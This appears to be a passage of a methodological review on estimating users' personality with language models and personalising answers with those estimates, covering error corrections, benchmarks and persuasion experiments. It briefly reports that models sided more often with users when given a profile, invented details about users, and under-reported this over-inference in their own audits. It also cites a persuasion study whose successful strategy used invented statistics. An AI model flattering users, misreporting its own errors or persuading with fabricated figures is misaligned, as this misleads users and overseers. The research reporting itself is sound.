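Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, simulated analyses that used scores produced by a model. Ordinary regression sometimes gave estimates close to half the true effect and sometimes considerably above it. They also reanalysed a study of over half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches on topics associated with women drew fewer reactions. After they corrected the estimates, most of the effects were 50–100% larger.

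One correction for estimation error needs no questionnaires. It builds two measures from separate random splits of the data and uses one as an instrument for the other, keeping only the variation they share. For personality, a team might score two halves of each chat history separately. But the method assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and its target is the score the model would give on average. If the model applies the same stereotype of bookkeepers to both halves of Ruth's chats, the correction won't remove the resulting bias.

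For shrunken estimates, the slope found is the true slope × r/s, where r is the correlation between the estimate and the trait and s is the standard deviation of the estimates. This assumes that the outcome is related to the estimate only through the trait, and that the trait has a variance of 1. The table uses r = 0.3 and a true slope of 0.5.

| Estimates | Spread s | Slope found |
|---|---|---|
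| Trait plus random noise | 3.33 | 0.045 |
| Same spread as the trait | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Shrunk to the best spread | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Compressed further | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The spread that minimises the loss also gives the right slope, because shrinkage turns classical error into something close to Berkson error. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes Berkson error as true values varying randomly around the measured one. This happens, for example, when a study assigns everyone in a town the town's average. Estimates that are too compressed exaggerate the effect, which is a risk with language models that place nearly everyone close to the middle. Shrinking doesn't restore lost information, so the correlation between estimate and outcome is the same in all four rows, as is the number of users needed to detect the effect.

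The good result in the third row holds when the noise is equal for everyone but can fail when some people's scores are noisier than others' (Chen, Gu and Kwon, 2025, *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*). Suppose heavy users write more, so the system shrinks their estimates less, and they also give higher ratings for reasons unrelated to personality. The amount of shrinkage is then related to the outcome, and the slope is wrong. Chen, Gu and Kwon recommend using the unshrunken scores and multiplying the slope by V/(V − N), where V is the variance of the scores and N is the average noise variance. If V is 1.5 and N is 0.5, a slope of 0.20 becomes 0.20 × 1.5/1.0 = 0.30. For language models, the noise variance is hard to find because the variation between runs is only part of it.

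### Correction with questionnaires from some of the users

Egami and Shin (2026) warn in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that an analysis can be substantially biased even when its labels are more than 90% accurate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users are highly anxious, and a model labels 90% of them and 95% of everyone else correctly. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but it flags 450 anxious users and 475 others as anxious, so about half of the flagged group is mislabelled. If anxious users are really 10 percentage points more likely to cancel a subscription, comparing flagged and unflagged users would show a difference of only about 4.8 points, even if the errors were unrelated to cancelling.

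The standard remedy is to obtain reference scores for a random subsample. Regression calibration, long used in nutrition research, works in three steps:

1. Give a random subsample of users the questionnaire.
2. In that subsample, regress the questionnaire score on the model's estimate and on the other variables in the planned analysis, such as age.
3. Use this regression to predict a score for every user, and run the analysis on the predicted scores.

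The second step is shrinkage with a measured weight, extended to the other variables. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* allows for an imperfect reference measure but recommends further analyses that vary the assumptions. Purely random error in the questionnaire does little harm because the questionnaire score is the outcome variable in the second step. A flattering bias that affects both the questionnaire and the chats does more harm.

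Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that measures the model's bias in the subsample and subtracts it. For a simple average, the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) amounts to

λ × (model's average, other users) + average of (questionnaire − λ × model's estimate), subsample

Suppose the model's extraversion estimates average 4.0 among 9,800 users without questionnaires. In the subsample of 200, questionnaire scores average 4.5 and the model's estimates average 4.1. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 4.0 + (4.5 − 4.1) = 4.4. For any fixed λ, the corrected average is unbiased no matter how biased the model is.

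λ matters for the same reason that the spread does in the loss model. If the estimates vary as much as the questionnaire scores and r = 0.3, setting λ to 1 makes the variance of the result at least 1.4 times the variance from the 200 questionnaires alone. The best λ, close to 0.3, reduces it to about 0.91 times the questionnaire-only variance, which is equivalent to adding roughly 20 questionnaires. A weak estimator is still safe to use after correction, but it saves very little data collection.

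*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that an audit of labels can easily find false positives by checking a sample of the small flagged group, but misses are harder to find because they are scattered through the large unflagged group. In the example above, only 50 of 9,075 unflagged users are anxious, so a random check of 200 would find about one. The paper also recommends that whoever checks the labels not know the outcome. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the form of the label affects efficiency, and recommends keeping the model's full set of probabilities, such as 60% introverted and 40% extraverted, instead of only the more likely label.

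Precision depends on the number of people, so a percentage is a poor guide to how many users need to complete a questionnaire. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) considers expert labels for 5–10% of the texts typically enough, but 5% of 400 users is only 20. At r = 0.3, 20 questionnaires can hardly establish that the estimates are related to the questionnaire scores at all. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for these corrections, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

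Egami and Shin propose a method for teams that can't obtain reference scores. It combines at least three imperfect labels, for example from different language models, and estimates each one's error rates from their pattern of agreement. Taking a majority vote instead and treating the result as error-free leaves the bias in place. The method assumes that the labels' errors are unrelated once the true label and the observed features of the text are taken into account. This assumption is doubtful for models that often make the same mistakes, but they provide ways to test it and report good results in a validation where it held only approximately.

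### When the answering model ignores or exaggerates the trait

The loss model assumes that the answer moves exactly as far as the estimate says. A language model may move it much less or much more. Suppose it multiplies an ideally shrunken estimate by a factor m. The loss becomes

1 − r² × m(2 − m)

A model that ignores the estimate (m = 0) gives the generic answer, with a loss of 1. Following the estimate exactly (m = 1) gives the full benefit, but doubling it (m = 2) brings the loss back to 1, whatever the value of r. At r = 0.3, tripling it (m = 3) raises the loss to 1.27. Labels make this kind of exaggeration likely. Ruth's shrunken score is 0.45 SD below average, but a model that sees the word "introverted" could plan for someone far more withdrawn.

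Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested how closely three small open models follow numerical personality scores. They wrote random Big Five scores from 0 to 100 into the prompt and had the model answer questionnaires in character. The recovered scores were typically 18 to 25 points off, compared with 28.9 for always answering 50. In the loss model's units, that is a loss of about 0.39 to 0.77, even though the scores in the prompt had no estimation error. When the researchers used a stronger method of control, altering one model's internal activity directly, human raters identified the more extreme speaker slightly more often than with prompting (79% against 73%), but their rating of how natural the dialogue was fell from 74 to 20 out of 100.

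The factor m also varies with the trait and the rest of the prompt. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* reports that openness and neuroticism showed clearly when prompted, but conscientiousness and agreeableness less so. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found that a statement about one trait kept only 2–10% of its effect when it was part of a full profile. They tested base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and effects that small are sensitive to rounding in the computation. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), assigned traits changed models' self-descriptions but did not consistently change their behaviour in tasks.

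Both failures appear in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which compared 248 disputes between people over an online purchase with simulated ones between models given similar personalities. No trait significantly predicted how well the people did, but in all three models, more agreeable agents got worse results. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models reproduced this. The human sample was too small to rule out weak effects of agreeableness, and the models are now old. Like most of these studies, this one tested role-play rather than advice.

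A model that responds more strongly to personal attributes isn't necessarily more accurate. In six of eight comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, the more responsive version of a model matched real survey answers less closely. Rescaling its probabilities removed nearly all of this disadvantage, much as shrinkage does for trait scores. Rescaling could not correct the direction of the differences between groups, which the models got right only 57–70% of the time.

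Information about the user can also make an answer worse, however accurate the estimate is. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a question about a cat, asked while a stored preference for lively gatherings was in the prompt. Words such as "lively" and "reunion", which had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the preference, became much more likely. The preference has no bearing on the ideal answer, so q = 0 and any movement away from the generic answer adds loss. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), descriptions of users with characteristics unrelated to the question tended to make factual answers less accurate. If a profile in the prompt adds a fixed loss of 0.1 in this way, an estimate with r = 0.3 can't make up for it, because the most it can gain is 0.09.

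## Benchmark tests of answers built on inferred profiles

According to the loss model, a poorly performed step anywhere between the profile and the answer limits what personalisation can achieve. Researchers can look for that step by giving a model the correct result of one step, such as the user's true trait, and measuring how much its answers improve. They can also put a known error into the profile and measure how much the answers change. Most of these experiments use invented users, because the researchers then know the intended answer for each one.

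### Supplying the correct trait

In *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could give upset people advice that suits their personality. They used language models to generate 3,504 personas, each with one high Big Five trait and one or two low ones. In 12,239 generated dialogues, these personas talk to a chatbot about their work and hobbies. Each persona then describes a distressing event, such as a crisis at work. The model being tested has to reply with advice based on one of eight coping strategies, which include solving the problem, turning to friends and seeking distraction.

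To find the intended strategy, a model must infer the persona's main trait from the dialogues, know which strategies suit that trait, and choose the one that best fits the event. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the benchmark's training data and tested them on 128 personas. They then repeated this with extra information that made one or more of the three steps unnecessary.

| What the model still had to do | One model | The other model |
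|---|---|---|
| Infer the trait, match it to strategies, choose one for the event | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| Match the trait to strategies, choose one for the event | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Infer the trait, match it to a strategy | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| Match the trait to a strategy | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Use a preferred strategy that the user had stated | 100% | 100% |

Supplying the trait added only three correct answers out of 128 for one model and five for the other. When the models no longer had to choose a strategy for the event, supplying the trait added 15 and 13. This fits the loss model, in which a better trait estimate improves answers little while a later step is weak. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is matching traits to strategies, because even with the other two steps removed, accuracy was far below the 100% that the models reached with a stated preference.

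The experiment understates the harm from poor trait estimates, because the traits were unusually easy to infer. The generated dialogues included speech typical of each trait and behaviour taken from personality questionnaires, and models trained to identify the trait were right more than 96% of the time. With real people, estimates from everyday chats correlate with questionnaire scores at only about .1 to .3, so supplying the true trait would correct many more errors.

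The models also did poorly compared with a very simple rule. Turning to friends is the intended strategy for 883 of the 3,504 personas, so a system that always recommended it would be right about 25% of the time if the test personas are typical. Six models that were only prompted averaged 21.5% without any dialogues, 18.4% with all of them and 24.2% with a summary. A system given each persona's trait that always chose the most common strategy for that trait would be right for 1,809 personas, or 52%, without any information about the event.

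Models can learn to use the link between trait and strategy from explicit examples. When the researchers trained them on worked reasoning that named the trait and the suitable strategies, accuracy rose by 44%, apparently in percentage points, since the paper reports its other differences that way. All the tested models are fairly small or old, and a current frontier model might do better without this training.

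### Benchmarks that decide what each trait prefers

A frontier model's advice might also differ from the answer key. Jiang and colleagues linked traits to strategies themselves, based on research into how people with different personalities regulate their emotions. For highly neurotic personas, the only strategies that count as correct are avoidance and suppression, which the paper defines as pushing unwanted thoughts out of awareness. The strategies anxious people often use don't necessarily help them, yet a model that advised an anxious user to talk to a friend would be marked wrong.

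The links that GPT-5-mini derived from the benchmark's data differed markedly from the official ones, so some of the low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement about what suits which users. Jiang and colleagues describe the official links as weak population-level tendencies that should not override a user's stated preferences.

*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the link from trait to preference into its data even more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,200 preferences, 120 for each end of the five traits, and a multiple-choice question for each preference. For example, one extraverted preference is to enjoy live music only from a standing area close to the action. Its question asks how to get tickets for a city music festival, and the intended answer is to choose the pit in front of the stage.

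The test gave a model five preferences, but not the one that belonged to the question, and the model had to choose one of four answers.

| Information about the user | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 50.5% | 38.0% |
| Five preferences from a mixture of traits | 29.3% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Five preferences from the same trait as the question | 63.0% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
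| The same five, labelled with the true trait | 76.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Gemma's rise from 29% to 76% mainly shows that models can continue a consistent pattern. It gives only limited support for filtering a user's history by personality. The researchers selected and labelled the preferences using the true traits, so no model had to infer anyone's personality. The comparison also made improvement likely, because the five matching preferences were written to express the same trait as the intended answer, while the mixed ones were written for different personalities and don't describe a coherent person.

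The questions also favour personalisation because Zhao and colleagues designed them so that a generic answer would tend to conflict with the user's preference. This is a sensible way to test whether a model uses what it has learned about someone, but it can't show how often a personalised answer would be better than a generic one in ordinary use.

The almost perfect scores of the stronger models may also partly reflect how the questions were made. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them and GPT-4o mini helped filter them. Human annotators who saw the actual preference and chose the option that best matched it picked the intended answer only 78% of the time. Models that beat this with only indirect evidence may associate introverts or careful people with the same preferences as Gemini does.

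In a more realistic test, a search component picked preferences for each question without trait labels. Gemma's accuracy was 30% with a standard search component and 43% with one the researchers had trained to treat preferences from the same trait as similar. This 13-point gain is a better guide to what a product might achieve than the rise to 76%, although the users were still synthetic.

Matching traits also helped less on PrefEval, an existing set of synthetic preferences that was not designed around personality. Accuracy was 46% without preferences, 68% with mixed preferences and 83% with preferences from the matching trait. Matching therefore added 15 points, compared with 34 for Gemma on the purpose-built questions. Zhao and colleagues call the improvement from mixed preferences slight, but it was 21 points, more than matching added.

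They also had Gemma infer traits from preferences, and it was right only 54.5% of the time. It recognised every preference written for the high end of a trait, so its accuracy for the low ends averaged about 9%. Always answering "high" would have scored 50%. The researchers suggest that training has made models reluctant to give people socially undesirable labels. A general tendency to answer "high" seems a better explanation, because Gemma also labelled most of the preferences written for low neuroticism as high, and high neuroticism is the undesirable label.

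The paper doesn't repeat the main test with these inferred labels in place of the true ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with realistic estimation errors. It does include a test that added two mismatched preferences to the five matching ones. Accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95% for GPT-4o mini and from 99.3% to 98% for Gemini. (The results for Gemma and a fourth model, Llama 3, are identical for every trait, probably because of a copying error.) Because the matching preferences still outnumbered the mismatched ones, this is a mild test of distraction and doesn't test the effect of a wrong personality estimate.

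### Missing traits and reversed preferences

Real people provide a better test of how much a trait matters. *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) collected reactions to 37 public health posters from 1,095 Americans who had also completed the BFI-2 personality questionnaire. Participants rated reactions such as their emotions, concern and motivation from 1 to 9. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these ratings, then hid parts of the participants' profiles from it.

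| Information about the participant | Predictions within two points |
|---|---|
| All personality scores and locus of control | 77.7% |
| The same with seven random scores hidden | 76.7% |
| The Big Five scores only | 74.2% |
| Locus of control only | 74.6% |
| Demographics only | 74.9% |
| Demographics with seven random facts hidden | 72.7% |
| Opinions on the health topic before seeing the poster | 80.1% |

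(Locus of control is how far people feel that they, rather than luck or others, determine what happens to them. The study measured it with four questions.)

Hiding seven scores lowered performance by only one percentage point, which Qadri and colleagues take as a sign that partial personality information can be enough. But the full profile contained a lot of repetition, because it included both the Big Five scores and 15 narrower ones, such as sociability and anxiety, that measure parts of the same five traits. Hiding the sociability score removes very little information if the model still has the extraversion score.

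The researchers had also trained the model on incomplete profiles, so it had learned to work without some of the scores. Wrong scores could do more damage than missing ones. If Ruth's extraversion score is missing, a model can assume she is like most people, but if the score is given as 2.5 instead of 5.0, her profile wrongly describes her as unlike most people.

The accuracy measure is also generous. It counts a prediction as correct if it is within two points of the person's rating, so a prediction of 5 is correct for any rating from 3 to 7. In the study's main test, a random baseline was correct 66% of the time. Big Five scores, four questions about control and a list of demographic facts were almost equally useful, and people's earlier opinions on the topic were more useful than any of them. This supports the earlier advice to estimate preferences directly.

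The predictions may have depended little on how well a poster suited a person. Given personality, demographics and locus of control, the model predicted ratings to within two points 78.1% of the time with the poster in the prompt and 81.9% without it. It seems to have learned more about how particular kinds of people use the rating scales than about how they respond to particular messages. A health campaign would need to predict those responses to decide which poster to show to whom.

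In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong, rather than missing, profile information. Their profiles had ten attributes, including age, health, emotional state and preferences. In one experiment, they reversed a stated preference, for instance from favouring option A to option B, on questions that called for a neutral answer. The response switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases.

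An assistant that follows the profile this closely will repeat almost any error in it in its answers. If estimates correlate with a preference at .3, they will place about 40% of users on the wrong side of the average. If answers then follow the profile 94.8% of the time, roughly 38% of users would get an answer that leans away from what they prefer.

That figure may be too high for questions in general, because the experiment seems to have concentrated on questions where models had already leaned towards the user. A complete reversal is also the most extreme error possible. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a model would lean less strongly if the profile described a preference as weak or uncertain. A system that shrinks its estimates would need to pass on that information.

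### How the profile reaches the model

Even a correct fact about a user can have different effects depending on how the model receives it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed ten demographic personas to seven models in six ways. Four of these put either a typical name or an explicit statement, such as the user's age, in either the user's message or the system prompt (an operator's background instructions to the model). The other two used earlier conversations, either written by real people from the demographic group or generated by a language model.

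The models then answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice, judgements about who was at fault in a personal conflict, and writing tasks on political issues. For each method, the researchers made 24 comparisons between age groups, genders or ethnic groups. Statements in the user's message led to significant differences in 20 of them, real conversations in nine, and names in the system prompt in one.

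The differences between groups also varied with the method used to signal the user's identity. When the prompt stated the user's age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. Other signs of age did not have this effect. On two of the tasks, earlier conversations tended to produce lower scores for White users and higher ones for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite. Real conversations made a significant difference in nine comparisons, and in seven of these no other method produced exactly the same differences between groups.

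These results are compatible with the very high correlations between the six methods (.91 to .96), which mostly reflect differences between questions. A question about chest pain will get more advice to see a doctor than one about a mild cold, whoever is asking, so two methods can correlate almost perfectly and still treat groups of users differently.

In the loss model, this is variation in m, the factor by which a model exaggerates or ignores an estimate. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a user's explicit statement as a request to take it into account. If so, a team that tests its system with explicit labels but deploys it with raw chat histories may overestimate how much the system personalises.

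The study tested only demographic facts, which limits its value as evidence about personality. It also used just five conversations for each group and did not control their topics, so some of the differences attributed to real conversations could come from what those five people happened to talk about. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are now old.

### Details the profile doesn't support

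An answering model can also add details about the user that nobody gave it. *The Personalization Mirage* measured this over-inference in 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received three facts about an invented person, such as a job, a hobby and a small event that day, and then carried out six tasks for that person. Claude Opus 4.7 classified each of the resulting 143,616 claims about the 150 people as restating the facts, taking one reasonable step beyond them, relying on a stereotype or having no basis. The last two categories count as over-inference.

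On average, 26% of a model's claims restated the facts, about 32% were reasonable steps and 42% were over-inference. The over-inference rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (35%) and highest for the small Qwen3-8B (49%). Inventions were about three times as common as stereotypes. The task mattered more than the model:

| Task | Restated facts | Reasonable steps | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 58% |
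| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Identify what stresses the user most | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 38% | 29% |
| Choose a birthday present | 40% | 33% | 27% |

A model that knows only three facts about someone can't describe their home without making things up, so the high rate for that task partly measures whether models refuse an impossible request. The overall figure of 42% depends on this choice of tasks, and a shop that uses a model only to recommend presents should expect a lower rate. The judge compared claims only with the three facts, not with the person's full description, so a correct guess still counted as over-inference, and 42% is not the share of claims that were false. In a check of 400 claims, one human annotator agreed with the judge's decisions on over-inference 95%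 of the time.

The models' classifications of their own claims were not a reliable way to compare them. Qwen3-8B put 13% of its claims in the two over-inference groups, while the external judge put 49% there. Kimi K2.5 put more of its claims in those groups than the judge did, at 58% compared with 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it, with a rank correlation of −.60.

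The paper presents this negative correlation as its most striking finding, but the 95% interval it reports runs from −.90 to .06. Leaving out Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models whose self-assessments were most lenient, weakens the correlation to −.33. This evidence is enough to reject self-reports as a way to choose the safest model, but too weak to show that the most confident models are generally the worst.

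Self-reports were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer contained more over-inference than that model's typical answer and another contained less, the model's own audit ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Nine of the 12 models scored above 75%. Developers could use such an audit to decide which answers to check, as long as they set a separate threshold for each model.

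Models were also far more accurate when they had to list their inferences about a person and link each to its evidence. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. A system might therefore make fewer unsupported claims if it listed its inferences first and used only those in its answer, but the study didn't test this.

Unsupported details can build up if a system stores them. In a small trial with two personas and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's stored profile grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. It still contained "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, so the growth is unsurprising, but the failure to correct an attribute that the user had contradicted is more worrying.

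### Losses on questions that need no profile

Many questions have the same best answer for everybody, but a profile can still make a model's answers to them less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models on questions adapted from standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They gave the models no personal information, a profile, memories of earlier chats, or both a profile and memories, and found that adding a profile reduced accuracy by up to 4.3%. However, *Who's Asking?* found that a profile relevant to the question can make factual answers more accurate.

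Irrelevant references to the user were much more common than wrong answers. The researchers had a language model score responses from 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references. With a profile in the prompt, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. With only chat memories, all the commercial models scored at least 98. One likely reason is that the system added the profile every time but looked up memories only when a question seemed to need them.

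Personalised answers can also leave out useful options, which is a less visible problem. For 100 open-ended requests for advice, the researchers pooled the suggestions that models made to 50 personas and had a language model mark which suggestions would be useful to each persona. Averaged over the 13 models, answers without personal information contained 81% of the useful options, compared with 43% for answers with a profile.

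If Ruth's assistant offers only variations on a quiet birthday dinner, for example, its error is harder for her to notice and correct, because the party is no longer on the list.

The size of this effect is uncertain. A regression in the same paper estimates that a profile reduces the share of useful options by only 0.055, or about 5 percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A shorter list isn't always worse, since people often want an assistant to narrow down their options, but the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, which is harder to defend as helpful selection.

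Profiles also made models more likely to side with the user. Wang and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and selected cases in which the community had decided that the poster did. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the user in 67.5% of these cases without a profile, and adding a profile raised the figure by 19.5 percentage points. The other sycophancy results are harder to interpret because the judge compared each personalised response with a general one and counted movement towards the user's preferences as sycophancy, which would include some successful personalisation. Wang and colleagues accept that the changes they measured may be desirable in some products.

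Requiring models to first consider whether the question needed personal information raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references from 16 to 91. But its share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%. With no personal information, the share was 83%. Such an instruction can evidently stop a model from mentioning irrelevant details more easily than it can stop those details from narrowing the answer.

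### Which links researchers have tested with known errors

These experiments change the information at several points in the chain, but seldom in a way that resembles the errors of a real estimator.

| Link | Controlled change | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Profile to trait | Jiang and colleagues replaced the model's inference with the true trait; Qadri and colleagues hid some trait scores | Trait scores with a realistic amount of error |
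| Trait to preference | Jiang and colleagues stated the preference directly | Links as weak as those among real people |
| Form of the profile | Weeber and colleagues conveyed the same demographic facts in six ways | The same comparison for personality traits |
| Preference to answer | Wang and colleagues reversed a preference; Zhao and colleagues added two mismatched ones | Preferences that are slightly wrong or marked as uncertain |

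None of these studies gave a model trait scores that correlated with the truth at, say, .1, .3 and .5, and then measured how the quality of its answers changed. Such an experiment would show how accurate an estimate must be before a personalised answer beats a generic one. For now, that threshold is only a prediction of the loss model. The experiment would need to add random errors of a chosen size to people's known questionnaire scores, then have the same people rate the resulting answers. Without the ratings, a benchmark can reward the wrong thing, as the test of predicting Amazon shoppers' clicks may have done.

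## What people gain from personalised answers

A personalised answer is worth producing only if it helps people more than a generic one. When the gain is small, the estimate of the user may be wrong, the trait may matter little for the task, or the model may use correct information poorly. Studies that take traits from questionnaires largely avoid wrong estimates, so their results indicate roughly how much personalisation could help with a very good estimator.

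### Messages matched to known traits

Most of these studies are about persuasion. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages for people with a particular psychological profile, such as a personality trait or a political ideology. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, these messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones, although one sub-study found no statistically significant effect on willingness to pay. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads worked better when they matched people's personality.

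Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage for demographic facts. They added each participant's details to a prompt and had GPT-4 write a political message in real time. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not measurably more so than the untargeted ones. In a published exchange with two of the researchers behind the personality studies, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that this doesn't show personalisation to be ineffective. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected their result to be a lower bound. Their result is also compatible with those of the personality studies, since a personality score and a list of demographic facts contain different information.

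Experiments published in 2025 didn't settle whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages about controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, summarise the result of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) as models being about 80% more persuasive when they know their opponent's demographics. That figure comes from a comparison with human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has as a debater. In Timm and colleagues' own experiment, with 33 people, the successful strategy combined personal data with invented statistics, so the gain can't be attributed to knowing people's traits.

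*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (January 2026) suggests that matching messages to personality works for some combinations of trait and topic but not others. The researchers split participants into high and low halves on a trait and compared how much each half liked a message written for high scorers. Only three of twelve comparisons, on smartwatches and flu vaccines, showed a matching effect, all for vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness. In those three, the halves differed in liking by about 0.7 SD, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .4 between trait and preference if both are normally distributed. If an estimate of the trait correlated at .3 with the questionnaire score, its correlation with preference would be only about .12. The study also included no generic message, so it can't show whether a matched message beats a good message written for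 everyone.

Rewording a message may not make it much more persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story. A choice's average effect was typically a correlation of about .10, so someone who sees the better version has about a 56% chance of being more persuaded than someone who sees the other. These choices mostly differ from personality matching, so the review is only weak evidence of the most that matching could achieve.

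### The right profile, the wrong profile and none

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared all three cases. GPT-4.5 and human writers composed short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. The posts were either generic or written for one of 24 audiences defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw three posts from GPT-4.5 and three from human writers: a generic one, one for their own group and one for an opposite group. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, the wrong profile was a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus.

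The table gives results from the second of two experiments, with 642 people. The donation figures cover posts by both kinds of writer, while the other rows cover only GPT-4.5's posts.

| Outcome | Right profile | Generic | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated per post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Reaction, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Persuasiveness, from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

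People donated more when the profile was right, but for GPT-4.5's posts the right profile did not significantly change reactions or persuasiveness, and the wrong profile clearly worsened both. Taken at face value, a mismatch worsened reactions about six times as much as a match improved them (0.19 against 0.03), so a system would have to choose the right profile 86% of the time to break even. The threshold for donations seems much lower, because the wrong profile barely reduced them.

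In the first experiment, with 658 people, the right profile did not significantly increase donations, and the wrong one reduced them. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the difference in results must be due to the new human writers, the new participants or chance.

These wrong profiles were wrong in nearly every respect. A real estimator usually gets some facts right, so an ordinary mistake may do less harm. Estimation error can't explain the small gains from the right profiles, because those profiles contained none. People's reactions to the wrong profiles also show that GPT-4.5 used the profile and that the content mattered to readers. Either the generic post already suited most people, or GPT-4.5 didn't use the correct profile well enough to improve on that post.

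### Big Five scores in exercise messages

In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (February 2026), Hofer, Haag and colleagues tested the effect of giving a language model people's Big Five scores from a questionnaire. Ninety people described five moments from the past week, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the messages it would have sent to encourage them to exercise, or chose to send nothing. It used four methods, from a plain prompt to fine-tuning, each with and without the person's scores. The participants rated the 2,345 messages on qualities such as relevance, appropriateness and effectiveness.

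Adding the scores made no detectable difference to any outcome when the researchers compared messages rated by the same person. The more elaborate methods also did no better than the plain prompt.

Hofer and colleagues put more weight on a comparison between participants. Those who happened to receive a larger share of personality-based messages rated their messages more favourably overall, and the researchers suggest that the benefit builds up with exposure. This evidence is weak because the shares ranged only from 40% to 57%. With about 26 messages per person, that is a difference of four or five messages, yet average ratings differed by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. To explain that gap, each of those messages would have needed a rating more than two points higher than the one it replaced. The shares also depended on when ChatGPT-4o sent messages, rather than on random assignment.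 The researchers found no strong links between the shares and the characteristics they measured, and they call for a longer study.

The personality scores came from the participants, so a model's wrong guesses can't explain why the individual messages didn't improve. But the study included no messages written for the wrong personality, so it can't show whether the Big Five matter little for this task or ChatGPT-4o expressed them poorly.

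### Five days of relationship advice

People might value personalisation more after using it for a while. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reported a randomised experiment in which 992 people talked with an assistant for 15–20 minutes on each of five days, about topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

The control group's assistant kept no information between days. The second group's assistant received a summary of the earlier conversations. The third group's assistant received a summary of a long survey covering the Big Five, Schwartz's values, moral and political views, life events, hobbies and goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the survey summaries and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "often stays on task".

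Participants rated the assistant with conversation summaries 0.67 SD more personalised than the control, and the one with survey summaries 0.79 SD more personalised. But they didn't find either one more competent or appropriate, feel closer to it, or regret sharing information any more or less. For competence, the 95% intervals rule out an initial difference of more than about 0.3 points in either direction. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days.

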